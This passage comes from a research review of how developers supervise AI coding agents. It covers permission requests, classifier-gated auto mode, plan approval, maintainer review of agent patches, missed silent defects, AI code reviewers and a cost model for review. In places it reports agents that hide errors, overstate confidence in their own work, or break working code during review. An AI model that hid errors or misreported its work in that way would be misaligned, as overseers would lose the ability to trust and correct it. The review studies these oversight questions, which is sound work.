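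Counting refactoring edits can't show where an agent should have refactored but didn't. Tian and colleagues used the most direct method so far, comparing agents with developers on the same issues, but they had only 128 issues and the models are old. Frequent later changes could mean that an agent left the code poorly structured, but they could also result from bugs it left or from a project that was developing quickly. Maintainers may also merge awkward code because it works, and 90 days may pass before anyone needs to extend it.

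A more precise method would be to look at what developers do just before they extend an agent's code. If they refactor it first, the project's history shows when the refactoring became worthwhile. Researchers could also count the functions that agents extracted but no later change used or edited, which would give some idea of how much of the agents' refactoring was unnecessary.

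## How developers supervise agents in practice

Public records also leave out how closely people supervised the agent. To find out, researchers have to watch developers work, survey them, or analyse records of their sessions with agents.

Developers supervise agents in five main ways, from closest to most distant: approving each action, approving a plan, watching and interrupting, reviewing the finished change, and checking only the outcome. They often combine these, for example by approving a plan, letting the agent work, and then reading the result. The choice affects who decides that code needs refactoring, because people can object to poor structure only if they see it or run into its effects.

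### Approving each action

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. In principle, this gives the user the final say over every refactoring, but each request shows only a small step. A developer approving the edits to `forge` in SlopCodeBench one at a time might have found each repetitive branch reasonable. Permission requests can stop unwanted refactoring, but they do little to reveal refactoring the agent should have done, because an agent doesn't ask for permission to leave code as it is.

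Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve them by reflex, but most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

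Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. An unnecessary method extraction in a local file is easy to undo and fits none of these categories. With auto mode on, the agent therefore makes small structural decisions without asking, unless the developer supervises it in some other way.

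### Approving a plan

A plan shows the developer what the agent intends to change before it writes any code. If the agent plans to add weight labels by copying the loop from `shipping_cost`, the developer can tell it to extract the loop first. In CodeTaste, planning alone helped only some models. A developer who reviews the plan can decide whether to refactor even if the agent didn't propose it, as long as the plan is detailed enough to show how the code will be structured.

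Users seem to think harder about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. The figures don't show how many of the rejected plans had a design problem. Some users may have rejected a plan because the agent misunderstood the request, or because they changed their minds after reading it.

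The most detailed evidence on planning comes from Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers use agents for about 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience, and the 13 they watched worked on tasks from their own jobs or side projects.

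Eleven of the 13 developers were building new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Nine worked it out themselves, and two revised a plan the agent had drafted. Two developers had plans with about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. On average, the 13 developers had the agent carry out 2.1 steps per prompt. Working in small batches gives a developer regular chances to restructure the code before the agent builds on it.

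### Watching and interrupting

Some developers let the agent act without asking but watch its work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this habit in millions of interactions across Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Blockchain News reports the main figures for Claude Code.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
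| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

The figure of over 40% is for users who have reached 750 sessions. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the same research shows that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt almost twice as often, although the rise is only four percentage points.

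People who approve more actions automatically also interrupt the agent more. A likely explanation is that someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, while someone who has turned off approval requests has to step in while the agent is working. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and the people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who chose to keep using the tool. The figures don't show what users objected to when they interrupted.

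A developer watching an agent work can catch too much refactoring more easily than too little. An agent that opens twenty files to fix one bug gives the developer an obvious reason to stop it, whereas a missing refactoring produces no unusual activity. One developer observed by Huang and colleagues had asked his agent to draw diagrams of a program, and said "Well, that's not nice" when he noticed that it had changed a file he was editing.

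### Reviewing the finished change

Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Five of them told the agent what to revise, and one explained that this kept the agent informed about the current state of the code. The other four edited the code themselves, which one said was quicker than explaining everything again later.

By the time a developer reviews the code, the agent has already made a decision about structure, which the reviewer can accept or reverse. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 67 of the 99 respondents said they had needed to modify the agent's code at least half the time during their most recent task. The question didn't distinguish bugs from poor structure, but one respondent wrote that the agent did badly at producing clean code "without my manual refactoring".

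### Checking only the outcome

Three of the 13 developers didn't necessarily read the agent's code. They ran the program, watched what it did and reported problems to the agent. All three were working outside their own field, so they might have learned less from reading the code than a specialist would. They still kept some control. Two refused to let the agent install extra libraries, and one traced a fault by hand with a debugger when the agent failed to fix it.

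When nobody reads the code, the agent decides by default whether to refactor. The developer learns about poor structure only from its effects, such as a bug that keeps coming back or a small request that takes the agent an hour. By then, the agent may have built several more features on the same code.

The most extreme version of this is vibe coding, in which the user trusts the agent and doesn't read the code. Huang and colleagues conclude that professional developers "do not vibe code". That fits most of their observations, but the three developers who judged the program mainly by its output came fairly close to vibe coding. All 13 developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

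Vibe coding looks much more common in a larger set of records. *SWE-Chat and the Bimodal Reality* (2026) reports that 41% of the 6,000 agent sessions in a Stanford University dataset of open-source developers were pure vibe coding. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, because their participants were experienced professionals and the Stanford figure counts sessions, not people. The same developer might read every line of a payment system but skip reading the code for a weekend prototype. One of the survey's respondents said that developers can efficiently vibe code prototypes of up to about 2,000 lines.

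### Four developers who explain their methods

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) treats supervision as a division of roles. The researchers started with the 2025 writings of four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. They sorted each paragraph by the action or responsibility it described, then grouped these by whether the person or the agent handled them. Three of the four wrote about deciding for themselves when to refactor, and Willison didn't discuss the question directly.

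Hashimoto's account shows most clearly why a developer might keep that decision. He was adding a new kind of update notification to Ghostty, his terminal program. The agent's code worked, but he thought its approach was obviously wrong and threw it away. He studied what the agent had done and traced the problem to the view model, the layer between the interface and the program's logic. He restructured that layer by hand, then asked the agent to update the code that depended on it and remove the old version.

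Hashimoto wanted a better view model because it would make later work easier for agents and people. He saw the need for this preparatory refactoring only because he read code that already worked and would have passed a test of the feature.

Ronacher reviews every line and takes responsibility for it. He warns that agents tend to hide errors and choose outdated libraries, and that someone without the right knowledge may not notice. An agent once built him a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can call a service. It worked, but it stored its data poorly and lacked a standard precaution against many users retrying at once.

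But Ronacher also thinks agents have improved the structure of his code, because refactoring now takes so little effort. He admits that he once talked himself into a design that was too complicated, then used a model to redo a large part of it early on.

Some of the work he hands over is much easier to check than a design. He says Claude moved all of a project's database tests to a new setup in an hour. The tests should still pass afterwards, so the developer knows what result to expect. The same applies to rewriting a program in another language when it already has a thorough test suite. Hashimoto had nothing similar to compare his view model with, so he had to rely on his own judgement.

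Willison gives agents small maintenance jobs that would otherwise interrupt his work, such as fixing warnings about outdated functions. For larger jobs, he prefers to decide on the approach and write a detailed specification himself. He finds the resulting code much less tiring to review because he only has to check that it does what he specified. He also says developers must prove that their code works before asking colleagues to review it.

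### Steinberger's use of detectors

Steinberger supervises less closely than the other three. He often runs three to eight agents at once and reads little of their code, although he keeps track of the main components and how they fit together. He says he spends about 20% of his time on refactoring and that agents do all of it, because doing it by hand would waste his time.

One developer used to set aside whole days for refactoring. Now he does it whenever prompts start taking too long or he notices something ugly in the code as it scrolls past. A slow prompt is a useful warning for someone who reads little code, because it may mean the agent is struggling with the code's structure, but it may also mean the task is hard.

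He also uses two static analysis tools, `jscpd` to find duplicate code and `knip` to find unused code. These suit his way of working because they point to places that need attention, so he doesn't have to read the whole project. `jscpd` also catches the duplication that agents tend to produce. Results from Hagatulah and colleagues suggest that listing specific faults helps.

Neither tool can detect whether a team has a good reason for the code it flags, such as the deliberately duplicated validation code that Sun and colleagues describe. An agent told to remove all duplicates would probably merge that code. Someone still has to know the reason or write it down where the agent will find it.

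Steinberger's idea of good structure is also unusual. He says he organises his projects so that agents can work in them efficiently, not so that he can. That may be sensible if only agents will read the code, but a team that still reads its own code might judge the same refactoring differently.

### What these accounts leave out

Ververs and colleagues chose the four developers because they were skilled, described their failures as well as their successes, and said they had no ties to companies that sell these tools. That makes their accounts more credible but less typical. Someone with less experience might not have recognised a badly structured view model. All four started using agents before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so they developed their methods with less reliable models.

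None of the accounts has a comparison group. Hashimoto believed restructuring the view model would help the agent, but nobody had an agent build the same features on the old version. Steinberger's projects may do well because of how he refactors them, because he is good at system design, or because he picks suitable projects. Developers are also less likely to publish a long account of a project they abandoned.

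One source is a recording of Steinberger coding live. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions of developers using AI in their editors, cautions that an audience may change how people work.

Developers' impressions of their own speed are weak evidence too. One respondent to Huang and colleagues' survey felt ten times as productive with agents but admitted this seemed exaggerated. The researchers also cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source maintainers were 19% slower when they could use AI.

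### Who should decide when to refactor

Ververs and colleagues ran a survey in August and September 2026 to see whether other developers agreed with the four. They asked who should do each of 19 tasks, with five possible answers from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, 242 gave usable responses, including 171 who used coding agents at least monthly. The table shows those 171 users' answers for the tasks closest to refactoring and supervision.

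| Task | Mainly or only the human | Both about equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the final judgement that a change is ready | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding when and why to refactor or clean up | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Removing small imperfections near the end | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Splitting work into parts that people can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
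| Carrying out mechanical refactoring, clean-up and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% |

Most users would keep the decision to refactor, and most would hand the mechanical work to the agent. These majorities are large enough that at least half of the users must hold both views. Only 9% would leave the decision mainly or entirely to the agent.

People who didn't regularly use agents were more cautious. Of the 69 in this group, 89% wanted a person to decide when to refactor. They were split on the mechanical work, which 46% would give mainly to the person and 40% mainly to the agent.

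The sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Their answers were very similar to those from elsewhere, so country probably matters little, but people who respond to a survey about agents may differ from those who ignore it. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and avoid precise claims.

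The survey also asked who *should* do each task, which may differ from who does it in practice. A developer can believe that people should decide when to refactor and still accept whatever structure the agent produces. "Mainly the human" could also include cases where the agent suggests a refactoring and the developer approves it.

Ververs and colleagues used the four bloggers' accounts to predict the survey results. Their predictions held for both refactoring tasks. They also expected people to keep splitting work into reviewable parts themselves, but users put this task near the middle of the scale. The researchers think that agents have become better at planning and that developers will keep handing over more. Comparing four bloggers with a survey can't establish a trend, though 68% of the users agreed that they let AI tools do more of their work as they gain experience.

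### How complexity changes the answer

Whether developers consider agents suitable also depends on the size and difficulty of the refactoring. Huang and colleagues counted how many of their survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refactoring, edits or clean-up | 14 | 0 |
| General refactoring or code improvement | 18 | 3 |
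| Complex refactoring or improving the architecture | 1 | 4 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Making high-level plans, such as a project's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checking | 5 | 23 |

Respondents liked using agents for refactoring that was simple or that they had already specified. One often just tells the agent to "refactor this function", choosing the function but letting the agent decide how to change it. Another avoids using agents for major changes to a project's structure.

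The numbers are small, especially for complex refactoring, which only five people mentioned. They come from answers to general questions about what agents did well or badly, so most respondents gave no opinion on any given task. The respondents were mostly interested in AI tools, and only about 6% of those invited replied. Their opinions date from 2025, and newer models are better at carrying out large refactorings.

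One of the 13 developers the researchers watched was refactoring, and he did all the editing himself. He didn't know the program well, so he had the agent explain its architecture and draw diagrams before he restructured the code. This reverses the usual division of work, in which the developer supplies the understanding and the agent writes the code. Refactoring by hand may be worth the extra time for someone who needs to learn the program anyway.

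### Decisions that nobody raises

Records of real sessions show a similar division between goals and details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

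Refactoring can involve choices of approach or choices about what code to write. Users would probably decide whether to reorganise the payment code before adding a new payment method, since that is a choice of approach. They usually let Claude decide what code to write, including whether to extract a loop or copy it. Many of these smaller choices can add up to a poor structure that nobody planned.

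The analysis probably missed many of these choices. If an agent copies a loop and neither it nor the user mentions the alternative, the transcript contains no discussion to classify. The researchers also excluded non-interactive sessions, where the agent works without a person replying and people presumably make even fewer of the detailed decisions.

Users who left more decisions to the agent also let it do more before checking in. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. Claude also took more actions per prompt when the user seemed expert at the task, averaging 12 compared with five for novices. Experts may be able to give instructions that need less correction.

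### Deciding about code that one hasn't read

Most developers surveyed by Ververs and colleagues wanted people to decide when to refactor, but that is difficult for someone who no longer knows the code. For a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34% of the agent users surveyed preferred to work closely with the agent instead of handing the task over, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. A common reason was wanting to understand the code.

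Some respondents worried about losing that understanding. One feared that if they delegated whole tasks, they would lose knowledge they needed, and found reading the agent's work so repetitive that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". This person would still approve every change, but the agent would in effect decide how to structure the code.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes an industry survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which also found that agents had sped up writing code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of software faults, paid for the survey and benefits if companies believe the findings.

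Developers have several ways to stay informed without writing the code themselves. One respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues has the agent build a prototype, then questions it until they understand how the code works. Another works with the agent to reach a shared understanding of the problem, lets it write the code alone and reviews the result. Both methods use some of the time the agent saves, but they give the developer a better basis for deciding what to refactor.

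## What human review adds and what automatic checks can replace

Reading an agent's code uses up some of the time the agent saves. The review is worthwhile if it catches problems that quicker checks, such as tests, would miss. Reviewers also learn how the code works, which helps them decide when to refactor it, but this benefit is harder to measure.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

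METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 agent-written patches much as they would review ordinary pull requests. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified in the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

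Maintainers don't always agree on what to merge, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these patches. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 patches, but the gap is large. Valid patches seldom failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid solution to only one.

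The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch, which was that it didn't properly solve the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. METR's text doesn't give the overall share of rejections due mainly to code quality, but it compares the models. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its patches fell short on code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

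Reviewers therefore caught faults in behaviour as well as in structure. "Code quality" also included wordy code and departures from a project's conventions, so code rejected for its quality may not have needed refactoring. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

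### What reviewers miss

The maintainers in METR's study knew their projects well. METR paid them by the hour and added a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, which gave them good reason to read carefully. Many reviewers have less time and know the code less well.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made the project's checks fail, and sometimes a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said they seldom looked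 closely at an agent's work unless something had gone wrong.

Poor structure is also easy to miss, because the program still works. But these defects were errors in what the code did, and researchers don't seem to have run a similar experiment on design yet. They could have an agent copy a loop instead of moving it into a shared function, or put two jobs in one function, and count how many reviewers object.

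In an experiment reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as the work of a person or an AI had no clear effect.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, and 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. Reviewers may act differently in practice when dozens of pull requests are waiting.

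### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. AI tools probably caused only part of this rise. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

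The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

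Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, but afterwards the typical reviewer was approving about twice as many pull requests without comment and commenting on no more than before.

The quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

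These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they reveal little about the code's structure. Suppose an agent prints parcel weights by copying the loop from `shipping_cost`. The labels are correct, so nobody reverts the change. Later, someone changes which items count as digital but updates only one copy. The developer who finds that mistake will probably fix the second copy, and the original pull request will still count as a success.

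Less human review also makes the merge rate harder to interpret, since a steady rate could mean that the code is as good as before or that reviewers are letting more problems through. The study ended only five months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when the share of AI-written pull requests began rising fastest, so much of the code was too new to have needed many changes. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability. To detect a decline in structure, they would need to track how long developers take to make later changes to the same files.

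Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate in AI developers' public projects was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

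### What each check covers

Automatic checks can take over some of the reviewer's work, but each covers only part of the judgement about refactoring.

| Check | Part of the judgement it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Making the change safely | Untested behaviour and poor structure |
| Static analysis | Noticing known smells | Good reasons to leave a smell alone |
| A limit on the size of a change | Stopping | Refactoring the agent should have done |
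| A second model | Making the change safely and reporting it accurately | Problems that depend on distant code |
| Revision after merging | Deciding when to refactor | Costs that build up before anyone acts |
| Human review | Potentially every part | Silent faults and faults in complicated changes |

Tests are the best automatic protection for refactoring because they can show that behaviour has changed, but they can also fail when nothing is wrong. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. For example, a test that calls an internal function by name will fail if an agent renames the function, even if the program behaves as before. Someone then has to decide whether to correct the code or the test.

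Static analysis can draw an agent's attention to code structure, as when CodeScene's reports led an agent to extract far more methods. It can also confirm that a code smell is gone, but not that the agent removed it in the best way.

A size limit is easy to enforce. A limit of 500 lines would have blocked the 16,881-line pull request in `balatro-rs`, but it would also block refactorings as large as those in CodeTaste unless the agent could split them into steps. A team could set a strict limit for bug fixes and let a person approve exceptions for planned refactoring.

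A second model reviewing code can find many bugs, although such reviews have also rejected or broken working code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. It also found 64.2% of the bugs they had caught only after merging, so it could help even where people already review the code. The reviewers had more trouble with bugs that didn't affect what the program did and with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code, and structural problems often have both features.

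Finding a problem doesn't guarantee better code. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) examined whether patches for 12 GitHub issues had different test results after another company's model reviewed them and they were revised. None of the 40 completed runs went from failing to passing or the reverse. The sample is too small to show that such reviews are useless, and the tests couldn't detect improvements in structure.

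Revision after merging has an advantage over the other checks because developers know more by then about what the code needs to do next. They can leave an awkward function alone until a new feature calls for preparatory refactoring. Waiting works if the function is still easy to change, but refactoring becomes harder if other code has come to depend on its structure. Many teams already revise agents' work before merging it, including 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied.

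### Turning reviewers' comments into rules

Much of what a human reviewer knows applies only to one project. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) describes an attempt to preserve this knowledge at GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company. The system, Kleene, turns human reviewers' past comments into rules. A developer can have Kleene review code before opening a pull request. The models it uses haven't seen the conversation in which an agent wrote the code.

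To avoid collecting rules that a model doesn't need, Kleene hides the human comment and asks a model to review the old code. The model gets up to three attempts to make the same point, and Kleene writes a rule only if they all fail. In effect, this selects comments where the person added something the model had missed.

During the 65 days studied, between July and September 2026, Kleene produced 1,799 comments that cited one of these rules and withheld about half of them. Of the 885 that remained, 190 (21%) had a recorded code change. This percentage doesn't measure how often developers agreed with Kleene, because Kleene made some of the changes automatically, developers left some comments without a decision, and 58 of the 190 comments shared a line with another comment that also had a recorded change.

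One example is close to a decision about when to refactor. A reviewer had asked a colleague to move repeated logic into a shared definition, and Kleene turned the request into a rule. It later found similar duplication and noted that the rule applied, but didn't request a change because the developers had already recorded the duplication as future work. That seems reasonable, though the researchers didn't assess whether Kleene was right not to request changes in such cases.

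They also tested how much the reviewers' knowledge helped. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 20 specially written code changes, 10 of which contained a problem it should report. It fully identified 3 of the 10 without any project knowledge, 8 with the original human comment and 10 with Kleene's rule. In five other cases, an exception to the rule applied, so the model should have requested nothing. It wrongly requested a change in one of these without project knowledge, four with the original comment and two with the rule. The experiment covered only five rules, but it suggests that written advice can help a model notice problems while also leading it to request unnecessary changes.

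Kleene still depends on people because its rules come from reviewers' comments. If a company's reviewers mostly approve code without commenting, Kleene will have little to turn into new rules.

### An illustration of when review pays

The value of reviewing a change depends on three quantities:

expected saving = chance of a bad change × chance of catching it × cost of a bad change

As an invented example, suppose 5% of an agent's changes are bad, a reviewer catches 60% of those, and each one that gets through takes 10 hours to undo. Reviewing a change then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, so a 20-minute review isn't quite worth the time. If a bad change took 80 hours to undo, the expected saving would be 2.4 hours, and the review would clearly be worthwhile.

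The time lost to poor structure again depends on how often developers change the code. If an awkward function adds 20 minutes to each later change, developers who change it every week lose about 17 hours a year, and the expected saving from review is about 31 minutes. If they change it twice a year, they lose 40 minutes, and the expected saving is about one minute.

The reviewer's chance of catching a fault matters just as much. If a change is so complicated that a reviewer would catch only 10% of serious faults, the expected saving on the 80-hour mistake falls from 2.4 hours to 24 minutes. Splitting the change into parts the reviewer can understand may then help more than asking for another approval.

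Automatic checks lower the value of human review by removing some bad changes first. The faults that remain may also be the hardest for a person to notice. The formula leaves out what reviewers learn from reading the code, so it understates the value of review for a team that needs to keep understanding its own program.

### How closely to supervise

METR's study provides the best evidence for closer supervision. Maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, even though the tasks were small (the original human patches changed about 17 lines on average). A team that relied only on tests would have accepted those patches. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that closer supervision requires more than an extra approval, since people can take part in a review and still miss the fault.

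The case for lighter supervision rests partly on the flat revert rate that He and colleagues reported. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also found that agents' merged pull requests were no more likely than human ones to introduce bugs. But people had accepted those pull requests, so the result doesn't show what would happen without review.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) is more relevant to structure. In this experiment, developers extended a program with or without AI assistants, and other developers then worked on the results. He et al. cite it as finding no loss of maintainability in the AI-assisted code. New duplication appeared in 9 of the 39 AI-assisted solutions and 4 of the 37 others, though chance could explain a gap that small. The developers were using assistants, not leaving an agent to work alone, so the result supports lighter checks on assisted work more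 than it supports removing people.

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes KubeStellar Console, a tool for managing groups of servers. Anderson maintains the project and lets agents merge changes and undo failed ones without approval, though a person still reviews high-risk changes. The project's tests, including 32 sets that run nightly, cover 91% of the code, and Anderson calls testing the most important investment. But this is one developer's account of his own system, and full autonomy had been in place for only about a week.

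Sun and colleagues propose a middle course in which agents refactor continuously and people set the priorities. Agents would weigh possible refactorings against the team's preferences and discard any that broke the tests. They would refer risky or uncertain cases to a developer and explain the expected benefits and side effects. The developer would judge the purpose of the change instead of inspecting every line, and the system would learn from the developer's decision.

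This is an untested research plan. Its success would depend on sending the right decisions to people. Agents are often overconfident about their own work, so a team would need to base its decision to step in on something other than the agent's confidence, such as how many parts of the program a change affects or how hard it would be to undo.
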